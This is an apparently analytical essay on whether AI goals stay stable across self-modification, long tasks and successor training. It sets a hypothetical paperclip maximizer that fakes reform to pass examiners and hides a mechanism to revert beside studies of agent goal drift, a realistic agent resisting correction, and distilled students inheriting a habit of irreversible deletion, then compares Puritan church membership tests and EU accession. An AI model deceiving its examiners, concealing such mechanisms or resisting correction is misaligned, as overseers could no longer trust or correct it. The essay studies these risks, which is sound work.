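How much the AI wants to help depends on how thoroughly it has reformed. Suppose lasting reform would produce 50 units of paperclips and 50 of human welfare, while reverting would produce 100 of paperclips and no human welfare. An AI that weighs the two equally values both outcomes at 50, so it has no reason to search. If it gives paperclips only a third of the weight, lasting reform is worth 50 and reverting 33, so searching is worth some effort. If examiners accept a half-reformed AI, it may not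 mind changing back.

The original AI could also make its successor less inclined to look for anything that might switch its goals back. Miller and colleagues mention that an AI changing its goals might limit its future self's desire to add further restrictions on change, or leave it with too much trust in its own memories. Inspectors could therefore ask the AI they are testing how it feels about its goals changing back. They should be suspicious if it says that it cares deeply about human welfare but doesn't mind whether it will still care next year.

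Even a thoroughly reformed AI may keep quiet about a mechanism for switching back if the inspectors exclude every candidate that has one. If the AI finds the mechanism before the test, it would do better to delete it secretly than to report it. If it can't delete the mechanism without help, it must either report it and be excluded, or say nothing and hope to deal with it later. The inspectors could instead offer to remove the mechanism from any AI that reports one, and then admit that AI.

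They should not extend this offer to mechanisms they find themselves. If they did, the original AI would get 50 even when its plot failed, so planting a mechanism would be worth trying whenever there was any chance of success. An amnesty for AIs that come forward before the test is safer, but with the numbers above it doesn't discourage planting either. When the reformed AI reports the mechanism, the outcome is still worth 50 to the original AI, and when it doesn't, the gamble is unchanged, so the threshold stays at one half. The amnesty would still lead to the removal of many mechanisms that the inspectors might have missed. A search after the test lowers the threshold to one third, because by then the plotter has already risked exclusion and may still fail to revert.

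### Goals chosen to influence others

The first reviewer worried mainly that people would cite the 2020 paper as evidence that AI is safer than they had thought. If powerful AIs bargain by adopting parts of each other's goals, the result depends on the goals they started with. If humans build a paperclip maximizer, the AI bargaining in their place has the goal of making paperclips. Miller and colleagues agreed, and added to their abstract that nothing in the analysis weakens arguments about the risks of AI.

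Some later formal work also deals with goals that agents adopt for strategic reasons, though it is mostly about threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes an idea it credits to Baumann. Suppose a company's AI negotiator has to protect a database that a blackmailer might delete. The company makes the negotiator care just as much about keeping the office door from being painted pink. The blackmailer can now demand the same ransom by threatening to paint the door, and if the talks fail, the door is painted but the database is not deleted. Unlike a policy of never giving in, this does not leave the blackmailer worse off.

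Surrogate goals are a special case of what Oesterheld and Conitzer call safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to a bargaining situation that leave no party worse off. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) continues this work. A surrogate goal has to be credible, because if the blackmailer thinks the negotiator will stop caring about the door as soon as he threatens it, he will threaten the database instead.

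Miller and colleagues give a stranger example, in which a paperclip maximizer expects to meet enemies. It publicly makes itself hate green paperclips so that its enemies will make as many as they can. Its hatred is sincere, even though it adopted the hatred as a trick.

The company with the pink door has a good reason to keep its negotiator's surrogate goal, because dropping it would put the database back in danger. The paperclip maximizer that rewrote its goal to pass a test has no similar reason to keep its new goal. Switching back would serve its original goal best once it controls the galaxy and nobody can take that control away.

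## Unplanned goal change in AI systems that learn and build successors

The paperclip maximizer rewrote its goals on purpose, to win over people who could turn it off. An AI's goals might also change without anyone, including the AI, intending it. The AI might edit its own code carelessly, or gradually shift from one task to another over months of work. If it helps train its replacement, the replacement may have slightly different goals. Mathematicians have studied careless self-editing in idealized agents. Evidence about the other kinds of change comes from experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

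### Agents that foresee their own changes

Omohundro argued that an AI would protect its goals, but not every AI would reason that way. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt and colleagues work out which ones would. At each step, their agent acts in the world and also chooses either the utility function or the policy (a rule for choosing actions) that it will have at the next step. It can always keep its current one.

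The agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step. It adds these up, multiplying each one by a discount factor γ (gamma) for every step it has to wait, so later steps count for less. If γ is 0.99, utility 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as utility now. The discounted total can be at most 1/(1−γ), which is 100 in this case.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chess program that earns reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that awards the maximum score whatever happens. What it does next depends on how it evaluates the future:

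- A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. It uses the bug, because afterwards every position will be worth the full score.
- An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its current utility function but doesn't realize that changing itself will change how it plays. It is indifferent to the bug and may use it by accident.
- A "realistic" agent also judges by its current utility function, and it foresees that its altered self would stop trying to win. It leaves the bug alone.

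The main theorem is that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by its original utility function. The proof works one step at a time. Switching to a policy that would choose worse actions later is itself a worse action now, so an agent that always takes the best action won't switch. The paper concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of self-modification and judges them by its current utility function.

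"Harmless" here means harmless to the original goal. If the designers specified that goal badly, the realistic agent will resist their attempts to fix it. If they wanted it to learn its values gradually, it may prefer to become an agent that has stopped learning. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chessboard software to make it report wins that never happened.

The proof also assumes that what the agent sees next depends on what it does, not on how it has modified itself. This assumption fails for the paperclip maximizer, because its examiners treated it better once it had changed its goals. So the theorem doesn't contradict the story in which a careful AI deliberately gives up its goal.

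### Small mistakes that grow

The realistic agent always picks the best action, which no real system could do in a complicated world. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens if the agent sometimes chooses slightly wrongly. They assume that its utility function and its beliefs about the world are correct, and that at the start its choice is worth at most ε (epsilon) less than the best one available, counting the whole discounted future.

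One might expect such an agent to stay within ε of the best forever. It needn't, because the limit applies to the future as it looks from step 1. Suppose that by step *t* the agent has turned itself into something that will lose an amount δ from then on. Seen from step 1, discounting shrinks that loss to γ^(*t*−1) × δ. This only has to be smaller than ε, so δ itself can be as large as ε/γ^(*t*−1). It can never exceed 1/(1−γ), because that is all there is to lose. The worst-case expected loss from step *t* onward is therefore

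min( ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1−γ) ).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the worst-case loss is about 0.03 after 100 steps, 1.5 after 500, and 31 after 800. It reaches its ceiling of 100 after roughly 917 steps.

For example, the agent might replace itself with a program that chooses perfectly for 917 steps and then as badly as possible forever. Judged from step 1, the later bad choices amount to a loss of just under 0.01, which is small enough for the agent to overlook. Examiners who watched the program for its first 900 steps would find nothing wrong with it.

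Making the agent more careful delays the worst case only a little. If ε is ten times smaller, the worst case reaches the ceiling after about 1,146 steps instead of 917. Making the agent more patient delays it much more, to about 11,500 steps with the original ε and a γ of 0.999.

Tětek and colleagues find that other defects don't grow in this way. Suppose an agent always chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong values, and misjudges the utility of each step by up to ε. Its worst-case loss is 2ε/(1−γ). If ε is again 0.01, that is 2, however long the agent runs. This agent guards its slightly wrong values as carefully as the realistic agent guards its correct ones. The two losses aren't exactly comparable, though, because ε is now an error about a single step rather than a shortfall over the whole future.

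A constant loss can also be very large. If the agent's values are right but its predictions of what it will see next are off by up to one percentage point, the paper's formula only limits the loss to 99.5 out of 100. The agent won't get worse over time, but it may be nearly useless from the start.

All these figures are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent will do this badly. They assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time, and that no human ever steps in to correct it. The growth also depends on discounting. Someone who cared as little about step 918 as the agent does would lose at most 0.01 by their own reckoning. But designers may use discounting only because planning for the distant future takes too much computing power, and bargainers who hand over a galaxy presumably care about its thousandth year nearly as much as its first.

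It is debatable whether the agent in the 917-step example has changed its values. Its utility function could stay the same while its policy stops serving that function. Everitt and colleagues point out, however, that any policy is the best one for some utility function, such as one that rewards following that policy. People living under the agent at step 918 would have little reason to care which description was right, but the agent's examiners should care, because inspecting the utility function would not have revealed the coming change in behavior.

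### Assigned goals in long tasks

People can give a language model a goal in words, though nobody can read a utility function off the model itself. The goal usually goes in a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before everything else the model reads. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether models stick to such a goal during a long task. They call a departure from it "goal drift".

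In their simulation, a language model manages a stock portfolio for a fictional firm. The system prompt tells it either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in, and no stock serves both goals. Every simulated quarter, the model reads news and emails from stakeholders that push it towards the other goal without ordering it to switch. The drift score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of the budget that the model puts into stocks that serve its assigned goal. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2, and the maximum is 1.

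Arike and colleagues ran the simulation 20 times for each of four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt only stated the goal, all four drifted. Models with the emissions goal scored between 0.25 and 0.37, and models with the profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Adding a sentence or two of instruction to pursue only that goal and ignore the other removed most of the drift.

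A second version tested whether a model would start to treat a means as an end. The model's real goal was to cut emissions, but it first had to make profits until the fund reached a certain size. The longer it had pursued profits, the worse it tended to be at returning to the emissions goal. GPT-4o mini drifted a lot after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some of which had a profit phase of 64 quarters. In the hardest runs, though, it was a little slow to sell those it already held.

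Arike and colleagues suspect that the models were copying their own earlier behavior. When they replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, the models drifted much less, so the length of the record was not the main cause. When they filled the same space with examples of the model answering in gibberish, drift rose with the number of examples. Most of the correlations they checked were not statistically significant, so they consider the evidence only suggestive.

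The drifting models weren't hiding anything. At the end of each run in the hardest version, the researchers asked the model what its goal was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. Asking again later would therefore have exposed much of the change that asking on the first day could not.

Arike and colleagues make no claims about the models' internal states, and their results are hard to translate into claims about values. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the steadiest model in the second version, but with a plain instruction to maximize profits it scored above 0.9, among the worst. The most effective messages appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest, qualities that developers deliberately train into these models. A model that gives up on profits after reading about environmental damage has drifted from its instruction, but it may be acting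 on values it had all along.

### Taking over another agent's work

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the stock-trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. When explicitly instructed to maximize profits, all of these models stuck to that goal for 30 quarters, apart from minor fluctuations.

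Then the researchers had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted, and gave them the full record of its decisions. Their instructions were still to maximize profits. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in their predecessor's direction. Models that reason at length before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

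In a harder version, GPT-4o mini had spent 32 quarters on a temporary goal before the switch. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reduced its drift score to zero within ten quarters of taking over. Most of the others understood the goal and spent new money accordingly, but didn't sell the stocks they had inherited.

This is a small-scale version of the problem of successors. Each newer model passed when the researchers tested it alone, but some failed once they had a predecessor's record to continue. To find out how a successor will behave, examiners would have to test it with the files it will inherit.

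The effect was weaker in a second setting, where the models ordered the queue in a hospital emergency room. Most of the models that took over there recovered fully, but Qwen3-235B did not. Their goal was to put insured patients first, and the pressure was to treat the sickest first. A model that switched to treating the sickest first would get a bad drift score, but most people would have a higher opinion of it. Such a model resembles the candidate who passed the slaveholders' test and later became an abolitionist.

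Menon and colleagues also ran the reverse test, in which a model maximized profits for 15 quarters before they rewrote its system prompt to make it minimize emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximizing profits. A tendency to continue whatever is already in the record can thus make a model seem quick to change goals in one test and resistant to changing them in another. Neither result is much evidence of how deeply a model holds a goal.

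A quick test of obedience could not replace the long simulation. When a user's message directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any other model outside the GPT family. Yet it was also among the models most likely to inherit drift.

### Narrow training with broad effects

This kind of drift depends on the record the model is reading, so restarting the model with an empty record removes it. Further training, however, changes the model itself. Developers often fine-tune a finished model by training it more on a small set of examples to make it better at a particular job.

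Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure computer code, can make it behave badly in general. Turner and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in models of several families and sizes, and with different training settings. In a later experiment by Betley's group, models that learned outdated names for birds sometimes wrote as if they were living in the 19th century. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this line of work.

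These are examples of value drift in the loose sense that nobody asked for the broader change. They would also be easy to miss, because a developer who fine-tunes a model on bird names will check whether it has learned the names, and a model with a new persona may still pass that check.

It is less clear whether the model has acquired new values. The bird experiment suggests that it may be adopting the kind of character who would have written the training examples. A character that appears only sometimes, and that another prompt might remove, is less stable than a final goal that the model pursues in every situation. But the model's bad advice can do as much damage in either case.

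### AI systems that help build their successors

AI systems already do some of the work of building their successors. If values can change at each replacement, the risk depends on how often replacements happen. The example of the factions assumed a 1% chance of change each year. If that chance applied to each replacement instead, and a faction replaced its AI ten times a year without correcting any mistakes, its chance of still holding the tested values after a century would fall from 37% to about 0.004%.

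A model can influence its successor through distillation, an ordinary training technique. A developer has a capable "teacher" model produce many examples, then trains a "student" model, often smaller and cheaper, to imitate them. The obvious precaution is to remove anything objectionable from the examples before training the student.

Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that this may not be enough. In the version of their experiment that Nief and colleagues describe, the researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer containing anything but numbers and fine-tune the student on the rest. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it may answer cats, although no animal was mentioned in its training examples. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning and produced it reliably with GPT-4o and the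 GPT-4.1 models, but less consistently with models with public weights. It also seems to require the two models to be closely related. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the trait did not pass on when teacher and student came from different base models.

Nief and colleagues ran their own experiments and consider the effect fragile. Most of the experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power. It leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size researchers call its rank. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, a love of cats passed on best at rank 8 and a love of eagles at rank 64, while a love of dolphins didn't pass on at any rank. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole model instead, the effect disappeared.

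Transmission also depended heavily on the system prompt. In one case, the researchers trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. When they asked the student about its favorite animal, 97.9% of its answers mentioned wolves under the same prompt, but only 0.9% did under a prompt that called it Qwen. Developers who worry about accidental transmission may find it reassuring that the conditions have to be right. But this also means that examiners could test a system under one prompt and miss a trait that would show up in nearly every answer under another.

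### A teacher that likes to delete things

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) tested whether a potentially harmful habit could pass from a teacher model to its students. The researchers fine-tuned the teacher, Llama-3.1-8B, on 150 tasks in which the right answer was to delete or terminate something. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for harmless office jobs such as listing files and producing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove" or "wipe", and trained the students on the rest.

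They tested the students on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where an agent could delete something or choose a milder step like archiving it. In one test the student only had to say what it would do. In another it had up to eight turns, could look into the matter first, and its actions took effect in a simulated system. Two control groups learned from teachers without the habit:

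| Student | Chose a destructive action first (plan only) | Destroyed something irreversibly (actions carried out) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no distillation | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Teacher trained on random harmless tasks | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| Teacher trained on the same tasks with reversible actions | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Teacher trained to delete | 35.5% | 33.9% |

The first column overstates how much destructiveness the students inherited from their teachers. Even students of harmless teachers became more destructive there, because they had learned from short plans to commit to one action immediately. When the students could investigate first, most of that increase disappeared, but students of the deleting teacher were still far more destructive than the others.

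*Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) similarly warns that data from a teacher with no special trait can shift a student. This general effect of distillation could explain one of Dang and colleagues' more surprising results, in which a trait seemed to pass between unrelated models. A student based on Qwen, a different family of models, chose destructive actions 25.5% of the time after learning from the Llama teacher, compared with 16.2% before. That increase of about 9 points is smaller than the 15-point increase in a Llama student whose teacher had no destructive habit.

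The results also varied so much that a developer could hardly predict from one student how the next would turn out. Dang and colleagues repeated the main experiment three times, and the students chose a destructive action first in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of trials. In the second run, removing one more training example and training again raised the figure from 8.8% to 27.8%.

Better filtering didn't solve the problem. The researchers had another language model read the remaining plans and flag any hint of destruction. This removed only one plan, and the average across the three runs did not fall. If anything, the surviving plans were more cautious than those of the control teacher, so a student that copied their visible content should have become more careful. The researchers don't know how the habit is passed on. The filter itself may convey information, because the deleting teacher's plans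 survive for some jobs and not for others. Imitating a teacher may also make the student more like it in every respect, including ones that never appear in the text.

This does not obviously fit with the fragility that Nief and colleagues found. They saw no transmission of animal preferences in Llama 3.1, the family that Dang and colleagues mainly used. The difference may lie in the data, since plans for office work are much more closely related to deleting files than lists of numbers are to a preference for cats. Dang and colleagues also used LoRA for all their student models, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models probably have. If the effect vanishes with full fine-tuning, as it did for animal preferences, many successors would be safe from it.

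The researchers trained some teachers to be destructive only when a trigger phrase appeared. The teachers learned this to some degree, but their students did not inherit it. This is encouraging because a teacher with a goal tied to a hidden date might likewise fail to pass on the date. However, the researchers caution that these teachers had learned the habit less strongly to begin with.

The students of the deleting teacher did about as well as the original model on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so those tests would not have raised suspicion. When the instructions explicitly forbade destroying anything, the students took destructive actions in only 0 to 3% of trials in almost every configuration. They showed the inherited habit mostly when nobody had told them what to do. Dang and colleagues therefore recommend testing both teacher and student on ambiguous tasks. Such tests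 would be particularly suitable for a candidate for an irrevocable grant, who will have to settle most questions without instructions after receiving it.

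## New England churches and the children who could not pass their parents' test

Testing successors separately from the people they succeed is an old idea. The Puritans who settled Massachusetts in the 1630s were Protestants who thought the Church of England was only half reformed and admitted almost everyone. They wanted churches of people whom God had already changed, so they examined every adult who applied for full membership, including the sons and daughters of members. Within about 20 years, they found that many of those sons and daughters never applied for full membership.

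### What a candidate had to tell

Boston's First Church began hearing candidates' accounts of their conversion in 1634, during a religious revival, and by 1640 churches throughout New England required them. Candidates also had to know Christian doctrine, be free of scandal and, according to *Infant Baptism & the Half-Way Covenant*, satisfy a membership committee. The congregation then heard each candidate describe how God had worked on them and decided whether to believe the account. Candidates who were believed agreed to the church's covenant, the promise that bound its members to God and to one another.

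The historian Edmund Morgan described the usual pattern of these conversion stories. The candidate learned what the Bible taught, became convinced of their own sinfulness, came to faith, struggled with doubt, and reached a genuine but imperfect assurance of salvation. Some doubt was normal in a real conversion, but a conscientious person with many doubts might conclude that they had never been converted.

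The Puritans believed that nobody could pass just by trying, because God had decided in advance whom to save. They could only pray and look for signs that God had acted. An AI that can rewrite its goals, by contrast, can make itself into what its examiners want.

Full members could take communion (the Lord's Supper) and have their children baptized, and the men could vote in both the church and the colony. In May 1631, the colony limited political rights to church members so that its voters would be "honest and good men", according to the text of the order in Teaching American History's *Massachusetts Election Agreement*. Macmillan's *Government by Puritans for Puritanism* explains that these voters, called freemen, chose the governor and other officials. According to the Lane Memorial Library, the colony's legislature, the General Court, relaxed the rule somewhat in 1647 to use the talents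 of able taxpayers outside the churches.

The ministers came to worry most that decent, churchgoing people would not claim a conversion, even though they had so much to gain by inventing one.

### Members by birth

The founders had also made it possible to enter the church by birth. They believed that God's covenant with each believer included the believer's children, as his covenant with Abraham had. A member's child was therefore a member from birth, and baptism marked that existing membership. The child still had to give an account of conversion before taking communion. Walker, in *The Creeds and Platforms of Congregationalism*, an 1893 collection of church documents, calls this inconsistent because the churches said they consisted only of people with a Christian character of their own, yet admitted some people because of their parents.

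This caused little trouble until the babies grew up. Walker writes that many of them became adults who knew the Bible, listened with interest in church, lived moral lives and wanted to raise their children as their parents had raised them. But they could not confidently say that they had felt God change their hearts. When they had babies, the churches had to decide whether to baptize those babies.

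The question had first come up in 1634, when a grandfather, apparently a member of the Dorchester church, wanted baptism for a grandchild whose parents had not joined. The Boston church advised allowing it if the grandfather took charge of the child's education. Richard Mather, who became Dorchester's minister, at first thought that churches should baptize only the children of converted members. By 1645 he had changed his mind. He argued that the parents had been born into the covenant and had done nothing to deserve expulsion, so they must still belong to it, and so must their children. Walker adds that if churches accepted membership by birth, they had no obvious authority to stop it after one generation.

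He says the churches had three choices. The first was to admit these people to everything, including communion, but that meant giving up the principle that members should be converted. The second was to declare that the baptized children had never been members, or no longer were. But a member could leave a Congregational church only by dying, transferring, withdrawing from a church in error or being excommunicated. Excommunication was for offenders, and these people lacked only something that God alone could give them. Excluding them would also have put them beyond church discipline and left church members a minority in their own towns.

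The churches eventually settled on the third course, giving such people some of the privileges of membership. The Ipswich church seems to have been the first to adopt the full scheme, in 1656.

### The terms of 1662

A meeting of ministers endorsed partial membership in 1657, but the argument continued, so the General Court called a synod, a formal assembly of ministers and lay delegates. It met three times in 1662. Hall and Joyce, in *The Half-Way Covenant of 1662*, report that more than 70 delegates attended and only ten or twelve dissented. Opponents nicknamed the result the Half-Way Covenant.

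Under its most disputed clause, the fifth proposition, a church should baptize the children of adults who had been members since childhood but had not claimed conversion. The parents had to understand Christian doctrine, publicly agree with it and lead lives free of scandal. They also had to "own the covenant", which meant standing before the church, giving themselves and their children to God, and accepting the church's discipline. The parents could not take communion or vote in the church until they gave evidence of conversion.

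These people made their promises wholeheartedly. In *The Salem Half-Way Covenant*, from 1665, the speaker repents of all their sins and promises to serve God until death, against the temptations of "the devil, the World, and my own flesh", but does not claim to have experienced conversion. In *Half-Way Covenant of a Boston church*, the new half-way member also promises to "carefully and sincerely labour" for better evidence of conversion, which might encourage them to seek communion. Partial membership was meant to lead to full membership.

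Opponents argued that if owning the covenant had its plain meaning, these people should be admitted to communion as well as having their children baptized. If it meant something less, they said, the synod had made it up, because the Bible did not mention it.

The synod's order of work suggests that practical need mattered more than Scripture. John Davenport, the minister of New Haven and one of the synod's chief critics, marveled that the delegates had voted on the propositions by June and put off the biblical proofs until September. Hall and Joyce found that the wording of the propositions stayed the same while a draft of the supporting arguments was heavily revised.

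### Members who feared being outvoted

Besides Davenport, the opponents included Charles Chauncy, the president of Harvard, and Increase Mather, who was stricter than his father Richard. They argued that baptizing the children of the unconverted would harden people in their sins. Nicholas Street, Davenport's colleague in New Haven, wrote that the half-way members would far outnumber the rest, and that he could not see how to stop them from demanding communion and the vote. In John Russell's colony, the right to vote depended on church membership, and Russell, of Hadley, thought that lowering the standard would "change our governors and government".

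Hall and Joyce say that Street's fears proved unfounded, but perhaps only because voting members in most churches refused to create any half-way members for about 15 years. The synod could only advise, and each congregation decided for itself. Ministers generally favored the change because they foresaw losing a large part of the population without it. Much of the resistance came from lay members, who had passed the test themselves and could vote on whether others should have to.

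The Dorchester church discussed a version of partial membership in 1655 and asked neighboring churches for advice. The Boston church urged it to wait, and the Dedham church did not feel it could go that far. Two years later, someone keeping the Dorchester church's records complained that the corruption of old England was creeping in. The church adopted the half-way practice in January 1677, more than seven years after Richard Mather died.

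Elsewhere the dispute split congregations. After Boston's First Church called Davenport as its minister, 28 members left to found another church, and for 14 years the two churches did not recognize each other's communion. A war with Native Americans that began in 1675 helped change people's minds, because many Puritans believed God was punishing the colony for leaving too many people outside the covenant. By the end of the century, about four in five Congregational churches in Massachusetts had adopted partial membership.

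Some of the examiners changed their minds too. Increase Mather came to support the Half-Way Covenant. John Warham, the minister at Windsor in Connecticut, introduced it in 1658 and decided in 1665 that he had been wrong. His church dropped it for three years and then resumed it. A child of the Windsor church could therefore have gone from eligible to ineligible and back without changing.

### Northampton's three ministers

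The church at Northampton, in western Massachusetts, had three ministers in a row who disagreed about whom to admit. Eleazar Mather, Increase's brother, openly opposed the synod. His successor, Solomon Stoddard, rejected both the strict test and the half-way compromise because he found nothing in the Bible about covenants belonging to local churches. He opened communion to people who professed Christianity and lived decently, whether or not they could describe a conversion.

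Stoddard called communion a "converting ordinance", meaning that taking it could help bring about the change that other churches demanded first. On this view, the church should not withhold communion until a candidate has the right values, because taking it may be how the candidate acquires them. The risk is that communion fails to change some people, and the church has already given it to them.

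Jonathan Edwards, Stoddard's grandson, succeeded him in 1729 and followed his practice for many years. He then came to think it was wrong, and in a 1749 book he argued that only people who could credibly profess a real Christian faith should take communion. He did not require the detailed conversion story that churches had once asked for, but Northampton still rejected his standard. The church dismissed him in 1750, though other quarrels with the town also contributed.

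Nearly everyone involved in that decision must have joined under the rule Edwards wanted to replace. A stricter test would have cast doubt on their standing and their children's. As in Dorchester earlier, members helped keep the kind of test they had passed, though Dorchester's was hard and Northampton's was easy.

### Had the children lost their faith?

According to one Massachusetts estimate from 1708, there were four half-way members for every full member. Historians disagree about why so few people went on to full membership.

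The older explanation is that faith had declined. In a 1933 article, Perry Miller saw the Half-Way Covenant as the point at which churches agreed "not to pry into the genuineness of any religious emotions" and settled for respectable behavior. Turley, in *Half-Way Covenant*, also says that piety based on personal experience was in decline by the 1660s. People at the time said much the same. Macmillan's *Religious Controversies and Economic Changes* quotes a poem in which the minister Michael Wigglesworth looks for "burning zeal" and finds "luke-warm Indifferency". This is better evidence of what ministers thought than of what their congregations believed. Wigglesworth was judging people who had stayed where they were born by the standard of a generation that had emigrated for its religion.

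Morgan and another historian, Robert Pope, thought instead that members of the second generation had religious experiences much like their parents' but were more inclined to doubt that these were real. In their view, such people stayed away from communion because they took it seriously. In a 1970 article, Pope called the decline of New England's faith a myth and described the change as churches maturing.

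Scruples of this kind certainly existed, and they lasted until at least 1789, when John Lewis, a Connecticut minister, published two sermons on forbearance towards "weak Consciences". Walker quotes Lewis's description of someone who wants to avoid every sin "yet fears to approach the table of the Lord". Lewis thought the church should still baptize this person's children. His sermons do not show how common such people were.

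The 1708 ratio fits either explanation. If nobody makes a false claim, the share of people who pass is the share who have the faith multiplied by the fraction of them who are willing to say so. One in five would pass if 25% had the faith and 80% of them claimed it, or if 80% had the faith and 25% of them claimed it. Most people have lost their parents' values in the first case and kept them in the second.

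The age at which people are counted also matters. EBSCO's *Half-Way Covenant* mentions a suggestion that people were having children before they had time to become full members. Suppose that in both generations 70% of people eventually join, at ages spread evenly between 20 and 45. Then 56% of 40-year-olds will be members, but only 14% of 25-year-olds with a first baby. A minister who compared the young parents of 1660 with the middle-aged founders he remembered would see a steep drop in membership, even if the two generations were equally devout.

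The founders were also an unusual group. Walker says that hardship in England had selected them from the mass of Puritans. Their children had not been selected this way, so one would expect fewer of them to have intense religious experiences, even if their parents had brought them up well. This difference between the generations is real, but it is not quite a decline, because it could appear without any of the children losing anything.

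The test may also have suited the founders better than it suited their children. *New England Church Relations* (1965) discusses an argument by Morgan and Geoffrey Nuttall that the New England way of running a church first developed in America. If so, the founders devised the test after having the experiences it tested for. Many of them had come to an intense faith within a national church they found spiritually dead, and could describe the change. Someone who had listened to Puritan sermons since infancy might believe just as firmly and have no change to describe. In that case, the churches had measured how people came to their faith, which had once been a good sign of whether they had it.

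Better evidence would have helped separate these explanations. Church records that follow people until they die would show whether they joined late or never joined. Comparing the accounts of children who did apply with those of their parents could show whether similar people were now telling different stories. Churches could also have asked people who stayed away what was stopping them.

The Half-Way Covenant dropped the requirement to claim conversion but kept most of the others, so it offers some evidence about why people had stayed away. If they had stayed away because they were indifferent, few would have promised lifelong obedience and accepted church discipline. A great many did, which counts against a simple loss of faith. But joining also got their babies baptized, which parents may want for reasons that have little to do with their own beliefs. The turnout is therefore clearer evidence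 that they wanted to belong to the church than of their reasons for wanting to.

### Three ways to treat heirs

Anyone who admits a group that will outlive its first members can choose among the churches' three options: test each new generation, let heirs inherit full standing, or let them inherit part of it and earn the rest. A union of states faces the same choice whenever a member state elects a new government.

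An example with invented numbers shows how the options differ. Suppose all the founders hold the required values. In each later generation, 80% of the children of people who hold these values also hold them, and nobody else acquires them. Only half of the people who hold them are confident enough to say so in a test, and nobody lies.

| Generation after the founders | Holds the values | Passes the test |
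|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 40% |
| Second | 64% | 32% |
| Third | 51% | 26% |
| Fourth | 41% | 20% |

Under repeated testing, everyone with full rights holds the founders' values. But the test excludes 60% of the first generation, even though two-thirds of those people hold the values too. By the fourth generation, only a fifth of people have full rights, and they govern everyone else. The excluded majority has little reason to support this arrangement, and the children of people who failed unfairly may come to resent both the test and the values.

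Automatic admission treats the faithful doubters fairly. It also gives the same rights to people who have changed, and they become the majority in the fourth generation. They can then rewrite the rules by an ordinary vote, without anyone having lied or broken a promise.

Partial standing reserves the vote for those who pass but keeps the others in the group, with some benefits and duties. Walker thought the New England churches would have done better either to admit all respectable people or to admit no one without evidence of conversion. He believed half-way membership satisfied people who might otherwise have gone on to a full conversion. The historian Mark Noll judges it more kindly. He thinks it held Puritan society together for several decades by keeping the younger generation officially in the church, while conversion remained the standard for full members.

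Walker and Noll disagree partly about what the test was for. Walker, who taught at a seminary, cared whether people converted, while Noll describes what kept a society together. Parties dividing up galaxies would probably side with Noll, since they need heirs to keep certain limits more than to feel a certain way. They could let a faction's heirs keep the worlds they live on but require them to pass a test before creating new kinds of minds. A doubter would then lose much less than everything, though somebody would have to be able to enforce the rule.

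Someone other than the founders also has to give the test in each generation. In Massachusetts, each church's current members gave it, so the standard changed as they did. Examiners from other factions might keep to the original standard for longer. But if they would inherit a galaxy whenever its heirs failed, they would have a reason to treat an honest doubt as a change in values.

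## Member states that depart from the European Union's values after joining

The European Union tests a country's values once, before it joins. Candidates must be democracies, so the government that passes the test will eventually be replaced by another, which takes over the country's seat, votes and share of the budget. New England churches faced a similar question when they argued for decades about whether to test the children of people who had already passed.

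### An examination for applicants only

The main conditions for membership date from June 1993, when the European Council, where the leaders of the member states meet, agreed in Copenhagen that the former communist countries of central and eastern Europe could join. It required a candidate to have achieved "stability of institutions guaranteeing democracy, the rule of law, human rights" and the protection of minorities. A candidate also needed a working market economy and the ability to take on the obligations of membership. Judging whether institutions are stable partly means predicting whether they will last, but the leaders didn't explain how to make that prediction.

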